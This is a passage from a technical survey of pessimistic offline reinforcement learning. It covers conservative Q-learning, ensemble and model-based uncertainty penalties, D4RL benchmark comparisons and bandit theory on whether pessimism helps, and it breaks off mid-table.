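Theorem 3.1 covers a simpler loss without the raising term. It lets the lowering term use any distribution of actions μ that stays within the actions in the data. For every recorded state and every action,

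Q̂(s, a) ≤ Q(s, a) − α × [discounted sum of μ/π_b] + [discounted sum of sampling errors],

where both sums follow π from that state and action onward. If α is large enough for the penalty to outweigh the sampling errors, every learned value is at or below the true one.

Theorem 3.2 covers the full loss, with the lowering term applied to the actions of π itself. Its bound is

V̂(s) ≤ V(s) − α × [discounted sum of χ²(π, π_b)] + [discounted sum of sampling errors],

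where V̂(s) is the average of Q̂(s, a) over the policy's actions. This theorem can't bound each action separately, because the raising term puts some values above their targets, such as that of the common action in the example. A bound on the average is all that the three-term proof in the previous section needs, however, and it is tighter. Without the raising term, the policy's average value in the example would fall by 6.44 instead of 5.44, and even the behavior policy's own value would fall by α at every step. Kumar and colleagues also show that the raising term has to use the behavior policy's actions. With any other distribution, some policy exists whose value the method can overestimate.

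The α required by Theorem 3.2 is inversely proportional to the chi-squared divergence, so it grows without limit as π approaches the behavior policy in some state. This probably does little harm, since such a policy mostly takes actions that are well represented in the data for that state. A more practical limitation is that the policy keeps changing during training. Another theorem covers this case, but only if the policy changes slowly relative to the Q-function, so Kumar and colleagues trained the policy with a learning rate about a tenth of the Q-function's. They extend the bound to linear functions and to networks that behave almost linearly during each gradient step, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

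Their experiments suggest that the bound can hold in practice. They compared the predicted values with the returns the policies earned on three Hopper datasets. CQL's predictions were too low by 7 to 43. Without the raising term, they were too low by 23 to 157. An earlier method that constrained the policy but not the values overestimated the returns on all three datasets, in one case by about 1,400.

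### The log-sum-exp version

In practice, CQL usually applies the lowering term to a distribution μ that tracks the current Q-function more closely than the policy does. For each state, μ maximizes the average of Q(s, a) plus the entropy of μ, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. The solution makes μ(a | s) proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), and the maximum is log Σ exp(Q(s, a)). The loss becomes

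α × average of [log Σ exp(Q(s, a)) − Q(s, a_data)] + ½ × Bellman error,

where a_data is the recorded action.

The log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum. For two actions with values 10 and 8, it is about 10.13, and 88 percent of the downward push falls on the higher value. The push on an action fades as its value drops below the others, so the value cannot fall without limit, as it can under the simpler loss.

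The bracket is also the negative logarithm of the probability that a policy proportional to exp(Q) would give to the recorded action, which is the standard loss for imitation learning. CQL therefore trains the Q-function both to satisfy the Bellman equation and to predict the behavior policy's actions.

When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the sum becomes an integral that the program has to estimate. Kumar and colleagues estimated it using 10 random actions and 10 actions from the current policy in each state. The estimate was noisy for a robotic hand with many joints, and a variant that weights actions from the previous policy trained more stably.

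They also tried both keeping α fixed and raising it automatically whenever the bracket exceeded a chosen threshold. The automatic version did better on locomotion tasks and far better on mazes, but it still requires choosing a threshold, which the theorems do not determine.

### Rare is not the same as uncertain

The penalty in CQL depends on how often the behavior policy took an action relative to the alternatives, not on the number of records. In the clinic example, where 2 of the 1,000 records are lucky recoveries on drug B, the estimated value of always giving B is 9. The ratio of probabilities for that policy is 1/0.002 = 500, so CQL subtracts 499α. At α = 0.01, the value of always giving B falls to about 4.0, well below the 8.2 for always giving A. The policy with the highest penalized value is a mixture that gives B to about 8 percent of ill patients, which does them little harm.

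Now suppose the clinic has a thousand times as many records in the same proportions, and all 2,000 patients on B recovered. B is clearly the better drug. But the ratio is still 500 and the penalty is still 499α, so at α = 0.01 the best penalized policy still gives B to only 8 percent of patients. That policy's true value is about 8.3, compared with 9 for always giving B. The lower confidence bound from the previous section would subtract only 9 × √(2/2,000) ≈ 0.28 from B's value, so that rule would switch to B.

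Reducing α as data accumulate partly solves the problem, and the theorems allow it. At α = 0.0003, the clinic would give B to everyone. But the same α applies to every state. Suppose the dataset also covers a second illness with only a thousand records, and one rare drug for it was given to just two patients, who both did well by luck. This α would leave that drug's value at 8.85, so CQL would overestimate a rarely used drug, which is the mistake it was designed to prevent.

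In an appendix, Kumar and colleagues describe a variant that divides the penalty by the number of records for each state and action, so the penalty shrinks toward zero as data accumulate. Like the count-based bounds in the previous section, this variant works only when states repeat.

An, Moon and colleagues (2021) make a related objection in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*. CQL penalizes an unrecorded action even if a neural network can predict its value well because it resembles recorded ones. Their method instead penalizes an action according to how much the value estimates of many Q-functions differ.

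### D4RL and the reported scores

Kumar and colleagues tested CQL mainly on D4RL (Datasets for Deep Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning). Earlier offline datasets came mostly from partly trained policies, and researchers had no common procedure for comparing methods. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) created D4RL to provide one, and added data from human demonstrations, hand-written controllers and mixtures of policies. Each task pairs a fixed dataset, typically of about a million steps, with a simulator that scores the finished policy. The benchmark uses simulators because scoring a policy on a real system requires new trials, and estimates from logs alone were not reliable enough.

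The locomotion tasks use Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, a two-legged walker. "Random" data come from an untrained policy, and "medium" data come from a policy whose training stopped partway. "Medium-replay" data contain everything recorded while training the medium policy, and "medium-expert" data mix equal amounts of expert and weaker behavior.

In AntMaze, a four-legged robot earns a reward only when it reaches a goal in a maze. Many recorded journeys end elsewhere, so a successful method has to join parts of different journeys. Adroit uses a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom, and some of its datasets contain only 25 human demonstrations. Researchers still use both AntMaze and Adroit, for example in *GoldenStart* (2026).

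The table compares D4RL scores from an August 2020 version of the CQL paper with those An and colleagues got when they reran the methods. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches an expert trained online. Imitation means copying the recorded actions. For the pen tasks, the 2020 column uses the CQL variant that weights actions from the previous policy.

| Dataset | Imitation, 2020 | CQL, 2020 | Imitation, rerun | CQL, rerun |
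|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 36.1 | 44.4 | 43.2 | 46.9 |
| Hopper medium | 29.0 | 58.0 | 54.1 | 61.9 |
| Walker2d medium | 6.6 | 79.2 | 70.9 | 79.5 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 11.8 | 48.6 | 16.6 | 86.3 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 11.3 | 26.7 | 20.3 | 76.8 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 35.8 | 62.4 | 44.0 | 95.0 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 111.9 | 111.0 | 53.9 | 96.9 |
| Adroit pen, human | 34.4 | 55.8 | 25.8 | 35.2 |
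| Adroit pen, cloned | 56.9 | 40.3 | 38.3 | 27.2 |

The rerun scores are higher than the published ones on some datasets and lower on others. An and colleagues used a corrected release of the locomotion datasets and trained for 3 million steps instead of 1 million, so comparing the columns is not a strict test of replication. The comparison also depends on which version of the CQL paper is used. For Hopper medium, An and colleagues list a published CQL score of 86.6, but the August 2020 version gives 58.0.

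On Adroit, they could not fully reproduce the published results. CQL's performance declined after about 200,000 steps, so they stopped training there. They suspected that the cause was an unreported setting or a small correction they had made to the code.

The imitation scores also changed, which affects how much better CQL looks than imitation. On Walker2d medium, CQL led imitation by 73 points in 2020 and by 9 in the rerun. On the medium-replay datasets, its lead is large in both sets of results. We would expect a method that estimates values to beat imitation there, because those datasets mix good and bad behavior.

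CQL's early results stood out most in the harder mazes. It scored 61 and 54 in the two medium mazes, where no other method scored above 8, and about 15 in the two large ones, where the others scored 0. It also did well on Atari games when data were scarce. With 1 percent of the records from an earlier training run, it scored about 14,000 on Q*bert, compared with 384 for the next best method. With 10 percent of the records, the other methods came much closer, and one beat CQL on Seaquest.

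### Milder penalties

Later variants try to keep CQL's protection while underestimating values less. One of them, Calibrated Q-learning, is mainly a preparation for further training online. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that an unseen action does no harm as long as its value stays below that of the best action in the data. Pushing it much lower creates a steep drop in value at the edge of the data. Because a neural network shares its weights across actions, this drop can also distort the values of nearby recorded actions.

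Their method, mildly conservative Q-learning (MCQ), therefore gives unseen actions a separate target. In the ideal version, this target is the highest value among the actions the behavior policy might take in that state, minus a tiny amount δ. If the recorded actions have values of 5 and 8, every unseen action gets a target just under 8. Recorded actions keep their ordinary Bellman targets. Lyu and colleagues prove that, with exact updates, the resulting policy is at least as good as the behavior policy.

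In continuous problems, the set of actions the behavior policy might take is unknown, so the practical version trains a generative model to imitate that policy, samples N actions from the model, and uses the highest of their values as the target. The loss is a weighted sum of the Bellman error on recorded actions and the squared difference between this target and the values of the learned policy's actions.

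The imitation model can itself produce unseen actions, and their values may be too high. Lyu and colleagues limit the resulting overestimate to

[1 − (1 − 2ε)^N] × r_max/(1 − γ),

where r_max is the largest possible reward and ε is the total variation distance between the imitation model and the behavior policy, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. They conclude that no erroneous overestimation occurs, but the bound is loose unless the model is very accurate. With ε = 0.01, N = 10, γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, it allows an overestimate of 18, on a scale where no policy can earn more than 100.

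The ideal version also does not protect against actions that are recorded but rare. In the small clinic dataset, B appears twice, so it counts as recorded and keeps its value of 9. The practical version would be more cautious, because ten samples from the imitation model would rarely include B, and the target for B would then be close to the value of A.

Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep CQL's penalty and change the target instead. CQL's target uses one recorded reward and then relies on the estimated value of the learned policy. Their method, Conservative Peng's Q(λ) or CPQL, draws on several consecutive recorded steps. It works backward through a recorded sequence, computing

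G_i = r_i + γ [(1 − λ) Q(s_{i+1}, π) + λ G_{i+1}],

where Q(s_{i+1}, π) is the value of the next state under the learned policy and λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, this is the one-step target. A higher λ gives more weight to what actually happened next in the data. The experiments use sequences of five steps.

With a fixed dataset and no penalty, repeated updates with this target converge to the Q-function of a mixed policy that, in each state, follows the behavior policy with probability λ and the learned policy with probability 1 − λ. Adding CQL's penalty lowers the mixture's estimated value by less than the learned policy's, because the penalty averages to zero over the behavior policy's actions. In the earlier two-action example, with λ = 0.5, one update lowers the mixture's value by 2.72, compared with 5.44 for the learned policy alone.

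The drawback is a bias toward whatever the data contain. Kim and Oh's bound on the loss relative to the optimal policy has one part that grows with λ and with the distance between the behavior policy and the optimal one. The other part is weighted by 1 − λ and contains probability ratios that can become very large when the learned policy moves away from the data. A high λ therefore suits good data, and Kim and Oh acknowledge that one-step targets may be better when the data are poor. Their guarantees are for the mixed policy, but the algorithm trains a policy network to maximize the learned values without mixing.

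The next table gives average scores computed from Kim and Oh's results. They took some of the scores for the older methods from published papers and got the others by rerunning the methods themselves.

| Method | Locomotion (15 datasets) | Adroit (8 datasets) | AntMaze (6 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 49.6 | 11.7 | 20.0 |
| CQL | 67.3 | 11.7 | 50.6 |
| MCQ | 79.2 | 15.5 | 46.4 |
| CPQL | 83.5 | 20.8 | 66.3 |

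Both milder methods clearly beat CQL on locomotion, which supports the view that CQL's penalty is often stronger than necessary. In the two large mazes, MCQ scored 2.5 and 7.5, compared with about 15 for CQL, while CPQL scored 42 and 47. CPQL was also less sensitive to α than CQL. When Kim and Oh varied α from 0.1 to 5 on Walker2d, CQL's scores changed sharply, while CPQL did well even with small values.

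Small differences between such averages mean little. An and colleagues' rerun of CQL on the same 15 locomotion datasets averages about 70, nearly 3 points above Kim and Oh's figure for the same algorithm. CPQL's 16-point lead over CQL is far larger than that difference, but its lead over the best ensemble penalty from 2021, which Kim and Oh leave out of their comparison, is less than 1 point.

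## Ensembles and per-action uncertainty penalties in control

An alternative to CQL's penalty on rare actions is to lower each action's estimated value according to its uncertainty. The relevant uncertainty is epistemic, which comes from having too little data and shrinks as more arrive. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness of the outcomes themselves. After a million patients, the clinic would know drug A's cure rate almost exactly, but it still couldn't predict whether the next patient will recover.

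A neural network also learns about an action from similar ones, so counting records is not enough to measure epistemic uncertainty. The usual substitute is to train an ensemble, a group of networks for the same task, and measure uncertainty by how much their outputs differ.

### What disagreement measures

The networks in a deep ensemble have the same design, data and loss, and differ only in their random initial weights. Training pulls their outputs toward the same targets for recorded actions. For other actions, the outputs still depend partly on the initial weights, so they spread out where the data provide little information. If an unrecorded action closely resembles recorded ones, the outputs tend to stay close together and the penalty is small.

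However, all the networks can agree on a wrong value. In the small clinic dataset, both patients on drug B recovered by luck. Every network that fits those two records closely will give B a value near 9, so the ensemble may hardly penalize B. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) derives a formula for the spread among very wide networks. The formula contains the initial weights and the recorded states and actions, but not the recorded rewards, so noisy rewards do not widen the spread. CQL makes the opposite mistake and still penalizes B heavily after 2,000 recoveries.

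Training each network on a different random resample of the 1,000 records would help only a little. About 14 percent of resamples would contain no patient on B, and B would still have a perfect record in the rest. Networks with the same design may also extrapolate in the same way, in which case they would agree on unsupported values far from the data.

### SAC-N: the lowest of many estimates

An and colleagues took soft actor-critic's safeguard, the lower of two Q-functions' values, and simply increased the number of Q-functions to N. In the resulting method, SAC-N, every Q-function trains toward the same target,

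r + γ [min over j of Q_j(s′, a′) − β log π(a′ | s′)],

where a′ is an action that the policy π samples in the next state. The last term is the algorithm's usual bonus for keeping the policy random. The policy then learns to prefer actions whose lowest estimate is high.

Taking the minimum amounts to using a lower confidence bound. Suppose the N estimates of an action's value are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. Their expected minimum is approximately

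m − σ × Φ⁻¹[(N − 0.393)/(N + 0.215)],

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For N = 10, the fraction is 0.941 and the penalty is 1.56 standard deviations, close to the exact value of 1.54. For N = 500, the fraction is 0.9988 and the penalty is about 3.03. The calculation mirrors the earlier one in which the largest of ten noisy estimates was about 1.5 standard deviations too high. Fifty times as many networks only double the penalty.

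An and colleagues checked that the penalty falls mainly on actions unlike those in the data. They trained ten Q-functions on the HalfCheetah medium dataset and measured the gap between the ensemble's mean and its minimum. Throughout training, the gap was much larger for random actions than for the behavior policy's actions, and adding networks increased the difference.

### EDAC: making the networks differ

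On the Hopper datasets, SAC-N needed 200 to 500 Q-functions to reach its best results. An and colleagues traced this to the Q-functions' gradients, which describe how each estimate changes with small changes in the action. Suppose two Q-functions both give a recorded action a value of 5. If both rise by 1 per unit in some direction, both give 8 at a distance of 3, and there is no penalty even if the data contain nothing there. If one instead falls by 1 per unit, the minimum at that distance is 2. When actions have several dimensions, the policy can exploit even a single direction in which the slopes agree.

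Ensemble-diversified actor-critic (EDAC) therefore adds a term to the loss of SAC-N:

η/(N − 1) × the sum over pairs i ≠ j of cos(∇Q_i, ∇Q_j),

averaged over recorded states and actions. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, and η sets the strength of the term. The Bellman error still pulls the networks toward the same values at recorded actions, while the new term pushes their slopes apart. The cost grows only in proportion to N, because the program can compute the term from the sum of the gradients without comparing every pair.

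This term is designed to increase the spread, so the spread no longer reflects only missing data. The added spread grows with distance from the recorded action, so EDAC partly penalizes distance as well.

EDAC needed fewer than 50 networks on Hopper. The table gives D4RL scores from An and colleagues' own runs.

| Dataset | Imitation | CQL | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random | 2.2 | 31.3 | 28.0 | 28.4 |
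| HalfCheetah medium | 43.2 | 46.9 | 67.5 | 65.9 |
| Hopper random | 3.7 | 5.3 | 31.3 | 25.3 |
| Hopper medium | 54.1 | 61.9 | 100.3 | 101.6 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 20.3 | 76.8 | 78.7 | 87.1 |
| Average of 18 locomotion datasets | 49.9 | 73.7 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| Adroit pen, human | 25.8 | 35.2 | 9.5 | 52.1 |
| Adroit pen, cloned | 38.3 | 27.2 | 64.1 | 68.2 |

Plain soft actor-critic, which uses two Q-functions, averaged 16.2 on the locomotion datasets, so most of SAC-N's score comes from the extra networks. SAC-N performed poorly on the human pen data, which contain only 5,000 steps, and EDAC's diversity term largely fixed the poor performance. On Hopper medium, EDAC took 31 seconds per thousand training steps, compared with 38 for CQL and 44 for SAC-N with 500 networks.

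SAC-N's Hopper result may be fragile. A rerun from CORL, a library of offline methods, gave SAC-N only 40.8 on Hopper medium, although CORL reproduced EDAC's score almost exactly.

### Unfamiliar actions that are worth taking

An and colleagues also measured how far each trained policy moves from the data, using the squared distance between its action and the recorded action for states in the medium datasets. SAC-N and EDAC chose from a wider range of actions than CQL and scored higher on those datasets, which suggests that CQL's penalty rules out some good but unfamiliar actions.

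An uncertainty penalty can allow actions outside the dataset if the ensemble's networks agree on their value. This only works if the data are varied enough. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that ensembles needed help on narrow datasets, such as those containing only expert behavior, and added a CQL-style penalty in those cases. Without examples of worse actions, the networks have little basis for predicting how much worse they are.

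### When a shared target turns a penalty into a bonus

SAC-N and EDAC apply the penalty inside the training target, which all the Q-functions share. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that a shared pessimistic target can raise a value estimate. Suppose a network extrapolates linearly from recorded points at 0 and 1 to a new point at 2, so its prediction is twice the value at 1 minus the value at 0. If the targets at 0 and 1 include penalties of 3 and 1, the penalties change the prediction by 2 × (−1) − (−3) = +1, which raises it.

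A simulation used linear Q-functions on small random datasets, with the mean minus one standard deviation as the shared target. In 221 of 1,000 runs, the supposed penalty was positive for at least one state and action.

Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG) lets each Q-function compute its own target from its own estimates. The policy then maximizes the ensemble's mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation. Errors can still build up within each network, but they show up as disagreement among the final estimates, and subtracting a standard deviation can never raise the value because it is never negative. MSG typically subtracts 4 or 8 standard deviations, which is more than taking the minimum over 500 networks would subtract.

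On the two large AntMaze datasets, MSG with 64 networks scored about 73 and 71, compared with published CQL scores of about 15. Versions with shared targets failed completely in the mazes, although their code differed from MSG's by only two lines. On locomotion, the shared minimum matched MSG with 4 networks, but with 64 its scores dropped significantly on 7 of 12 datasets. This drop seems to conflict with SAC-N's good results with 500 networks. An and colleagues chose the number of networks separately for different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

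Ghasemipour and colleagues also tried ensembles that need less compute, including networks that share all but their last layer. These were competitive on locomotion but failed in the mazes at most settings. This is a problem for large networks, including the reward models used to train language models, because separate copies take a lot of compute.

### Penalties on a learned model of the environment

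A different family of methods first trains a model of the environment, which predicts the next state and reward, and then trains a policy on simulated steps. The policy can exploit errors in the model just as it can exploit errors in a Q-function. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every simulated step:

r(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

where u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's error.

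The size of λ follows from an exact formula for the model's error in estimating a policy's value. Let V be the policy's true value function, and let G(s, a) be the average of V over the model's predicted next states minus its average over the true next states. The policy's value in the model exceeds its true value by γ times the discounted sum of G along simulated runs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so G is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions. The penalized value is therefore a lower bound on the true value if λ = γ/(1 − γ) and u is never below this distance.

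In the clinic, λ is 9, and with a margin of √(2/N) for each cure rate, the penalties are the same as in pessimistic value iteration.

Yu and colleagues prove that the learned policy's return falls short of any comparator policy's by at most 2λ times the discounted sum of u along the comparator's simulated runs. The theorem assumes that u is at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action. Their practical version does not satisfy this assumption. It uses an ensemble of networks that each predict a normal distribution over outcomes, and it sets u to the largest standard deviation that any network predicts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees" and tune λ by hand.

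That standard deviation also mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty, as *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out. A network can predict little noise and still be wrong about the average outcome. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares several penalties on simulated Hopper runs and finds that the variance of the whole ensemble tracks the model's true error most closely. Successful penalties tracked the model's error more than distance from the data, so they could be small even far from the data.

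MOPO does best on tasks that require behavior outside the data. Yu and colleagues took records of HalfCheetah learning to run and changed the reward to favor jumping. Under the new reward, the best recorded run had a return of about 1,800. MOPO reached about 4,000, compared with 3,000 for the same approach without a penalty and 1,100 for the best model-free method. In a second task, which required a four-legged robot to run at an angle, the penalty raised the return from 14 to about 2,500. MOPO did worse on ordinary medium datasets, which contain less varied actions. It scored 18 on Walker2d medium, compared with 81 for a method that stays close to the behavior policy.

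*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a sharp cutoff instead of a gradual penalty. It divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. Any simulated run that reaches an unknown pair moves to a state called HALT, where it stays and collects a low reward. MOPO lets a policy take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states.

For rewards between −1 and 1, the policy's loss relative to the optimal policy is at most

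4γα/(1 − γ)² + [2/(1 − γ)] × average of γ^T,

plus terms for imperfect planning and for errors in the starting states. Here α is the largest model error on any known pair, and T is the time at which the optimal policy first reaches an unknown pair. With γ = 0.99, the second term is about 73 if T is 100 and 1.3 if T is 500. The first term is about 40 even at α = 0.001, on a scale where values range from −100 to 100.

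The theorem requires a guarantee that the model's error is at most α on every known pair. In practice, MOReL labels a pair unknown when the largest distance between two networks' predictions exceeds a threshold, as *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes. If all the networks make the same error on a pair, MOReL will label it known. The practical method still had the best results in 12 of the 20 settings that Kidambi and colleagues tested.

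Both designs remain in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a MOPO-style penalty in training for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulated runs at unreliable pairs, as MOReL does, but without the large negative reward.

### Reshaping and calibrating the estimate

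SAC-N penalizes disagreement between its value networks by taking the lowest estimate for each action separately. Suppose one network values two actions at 10 and 4, and another values them at 4 and 10. For a policy that chooses each action half the time, SAC-N computes a value of 4, although both networks put that policy's value at 7. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) instead treats the estimates for all actions in a state as one vector and takes the worst case over a set of plausible vectors. SAC-N corresponds to a box-shaped set. With an ellipsoid, the result is the mean of the networks' estimates of the policy's value, minus a multiple of their standard deviation. In this example the standard deviation is zero, so the result is 7. Policy-level bounds have the same advantage over per-action bounds, and the ellipsoid applies it within a single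 state.

Their method works only with discrete actions. They tested it on datasets of different sizes, collected by behavior policies that differed in risk sensitivity. The scores below are averaged over those policies and use ellipsoids fitted to 90 percent of the ensemble's estimates.

| Task and dataset | SAC-N | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, smallest | 47 | 60 |
| RiverSwim, 100 times larger | 99 | 100 |
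| LunarLander, 1,000 steps | 69 | 97 |
| LunarLander, 100,000 steps | 98 | 104 |
| CartPole, 1,000 steps | 76 | 79 |

The shape of the set matters most when data are scarce. Another version replaces the ensemble with an Epinet, a single network with an extra random input that changes its estimates. On LunarLander, it took 0.10 seconds per training epoch, compared with 0.35 for SAC-N, and scored about as well as the ensemble ellipsoid. It beat SAC-N in all five Atari games tested. It beat CQL in three and lost to it in two, but most of the differences from CQL were too small to mean much with three runs per game. Chenreddy and Delage report no scores for EDAC.

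They also note that the training loss fits all the estimates to one target, so the estimates can collapse to a single value without early stopping or some other regularization. Their spread therefore depends on training choices as well as on the data.

*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) tries to make ensemble disagreement comparable across tasks, since a spread of 0.5 may be large in one task and small in another. It holds back 20 percent of the data, sets q to the 90th percentile of the Bellman errors there, and divides the ensemble's spread in each state by q. UNIQ builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns only from recorded actions. In IQL, a setting τ determines whether a state's value reflects the average recorded action (τ = 0.5) or something closer to the best one (τ near 1). UNIQ lowers τ as this ratio of spread to q rises. In most tasks, τ is about 0.9 when the ratio is near 0, 0.7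 when it is 1, and 0.5 when it is 2 or more.

The level q comes from conformal prediction, which guarantees that a new error from the same distribution will fall below q with at least 90 percent probability. This guarantee covers Bellman errors on data like the records, but not the ensemble's spread in a particular state or the states that a new policy would reach. Upadhyay therefore describes q as a global rescaling.

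Across nine locomotion datasets, UNIQ averaged 85.2, compared with 81.6 for IQL and 92.9 for EDAC. It used about 250 MB of memory, compared with an estimated 2,500 MB for EDAC. The evidence that calibration caused the gain over IQL is weak. UNIQ also subtracts a multiple κ of the spread from its targets, and Upadhyay chose κ separately for different tasks. On Hopper medium-replay, UNIQ scored 59.3 with calibration and 16.1 without it, but the two runs used different values of κ. With the κ from the uncalibrated run, the calibrated version scored 13.7.

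The score of 59.3 is hard to reconcile with the main result for that dataset, an average of 101.6 over three runs. If it came from one of those runs, the other two would have to average about 123, higher than any Hopper score in the comparison. Shorter training might explain the gap, since UNIQ's score on this dataset stayed low until about 700,000 steps.

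## Is pessimism needed? Objections from theory and benchmarks

The usual argument for pessimism has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Value estimates are unreliable for actions that the data cover poorly.
2. A search for the highest estimate tends to find overestimates.
3. No new data arrive to correct them.
4. Therefore, the learner should mark down uncertain actions.

Each of the three premises holds only in some settings. Even when all three hold, the conclusion depends on a further assumption about what the data contain.

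### Testing the premises

Whether estimates are reliable depends on the dataset. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) lists common coverage assumptions from strong to weak. The strongest requires the behavior policy to take every action in every reachable state with positive probability. With enough such data, ordinary estimates are accurate everywhere and pessimism has little to correct. But a problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10,000 state-action pairs, so the rarest pair makes up at most one record in 10,000. The weakest assumption is single-policy coverage, which is closer to what to expect from the logs of a good doctor or driver.

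Pessimism changes which action is chosen only when some estimates are more uncertain than others. If every arm of a bandit has the same number of records, the LCB rule picks the same arm as the greedy rule, even though the highest estimate still tends to be an overestimate.

The premise that nothing corrects mistakes is true during training, but not always afterward. A policy with memory can try an unfamiliar action during deployment, observe the result and adjust its later actions.

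The conclusion is the least secure part of the argument. An uncertain action may be much worse than its estimate or much better. Marking it down makes one mistake less likely and the opposite mistake more likely, so we need a reason to worry more about the first. (Some proofs also drop pessimism when the objective contains a KL penalty, which a later section discusses.)

### Three rules with nearly the same worst case

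Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study this last step in a bandit with a fixed number of records for each arm. They consider rules that pick the arm with the highest value of

average reward + α/√n,

where n is the arm's number of records. A negative α gives the LCB rule, and α = 0 gives the greedy rule. A positive α gives the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which is optimistic and favors uncertain arms.

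Provably, no rule can guarantee an expected loss below a constant times 1/√n_min, where n_min is the number of records for the least-recorded arm. For suitable values of α, the pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules all match this bound up to a logarithmic factor, so they are about equally good by this standard, called minimax optimality.

A small example shows why. Suppose arm A has so many records that we practically know its mean, 0.5. Arm B has one record, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, and its true mean is either 0 or 1. With α at −1, 0 and 1, the expected losses are:

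| True mean of B | LCB | Greedy | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

LCB wins if B is bad and UCB wins if B is good. A single noisy record can't settle which case we are in.

With three arms, greedy can beat both LCB and UCB. Suppose A again has a mean of 0.5 and 10,000 records, B has a mean of 0.8 and 25 records, and C has a mean of 0 and 4 records. With margins of 2/√n, LCB usually picks A because it subtracts 0.4 from B's average, while UCB often picks C because it adds 1 to C's average. The expected losses are about 0.07 for greedy, 0.20 for LCB and 0.28 for UCB.

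Rashidinejad and colleagues found that LCB has a much better worst case than greedy. Their result is compatible with that of Xiao and colleagues because the two papers take the worst case over different sets of problems. Rashidinejad and colleagues limit the coverage coefficient of the best arm, which excludes problems where that arm is nearly absent from the data. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of records for each arm and allow any arm to be the best, including one with a single record.

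They also prove that no rule can come within a constant factor of the best achievable loss on every problem. This is less serious than it sounds, because the ratio of two losses can be enormous even when both are negligible. In the pair of problems used for the proof, with 100 records for the rarer arm, greedy picks the wrong arm less than once in a million tries, and a rule that happens to lean toward the better arm makes that mistake far less often.

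The theory does give some reasons to prefer LCB. According to Xiao and colleagues' upper bounds, LCB does well if at least one good arm has many records, while UCB needs many records for every arm that is worse than some good arm, which is usually a harder condition to meet. Suppose that five of ten arms, chosen at random, have unlimited records and the others have one each. The bound for LCB is then lower than the bound for UCB with probability at least 251/252, because UCB's bound can be as low or lower only if the five arms with unlimited records are the five worst. In simulations too, LCB was the best of the three rules on a growing share of such problems as the number of arms rose, but with two arms LCB and UCB were each best half the time.

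Another criterion separates the rules more sharply. It divides the loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value when we already know which arm is best. This estimate is easier when the best arm has more records, so the same loss then gives a higher ratio. For LCB, the ratio never exceeds a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the total number of records. For greedy and UCB, it can exceed this bound by an arbitrarily large factor, depending on the problem.

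The criterion favors pessimism partly because it gives the most weight to problems that suit pessimism. Xiao and colleagues present the criterion as a characterization of when pessimism helps, namely when the data are informative about the best option's value. The original argument lacks this assumption. A defender can reply that the assumption is often reasonable, since most logs come from people or programs that were trying to do well, and that no rule can reliably find an option that barely appears in the data. This reply is much weaker for logs from a random or incompetent policy. The lower bound is also useful to a clinic deciding whether to change its practice.

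### Good scores from the wrong rewards

Benchmark scores, such as those for CQL and the ensemble methods, are also part of the case for pessimism. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) tested what those scores measure by replacing the rewards in standard datasets with wrong ones. The new reward was zero at every step, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed.

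The experiments covered about 16,000 policies trained on 15 D4RL locomotion datasets, 15 Meta-World robot-arm tasks and a set of safety tasks. The wrong-reward tests used five algorithms: CQL, IQL, PSPI (the practical version of Xie and colleagues' policy-level method), ATAC (which also trains a policy against a pessimistic Q-function) and the decision transformer (which does not explicitly maximize reward). Each policy's score uses the true reward.

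For Hopper and Walker2d, Li and colleagues also deleted the recorded steps in which the robot falls, so that a fall takes the robot outside the data. The table therefore includes runs with the true reward and the same deletions. It has no such runs for HalfCheetah, whose episodes never end early.

| Dataset and method | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
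| Hopper random, ATAC | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper medium, ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
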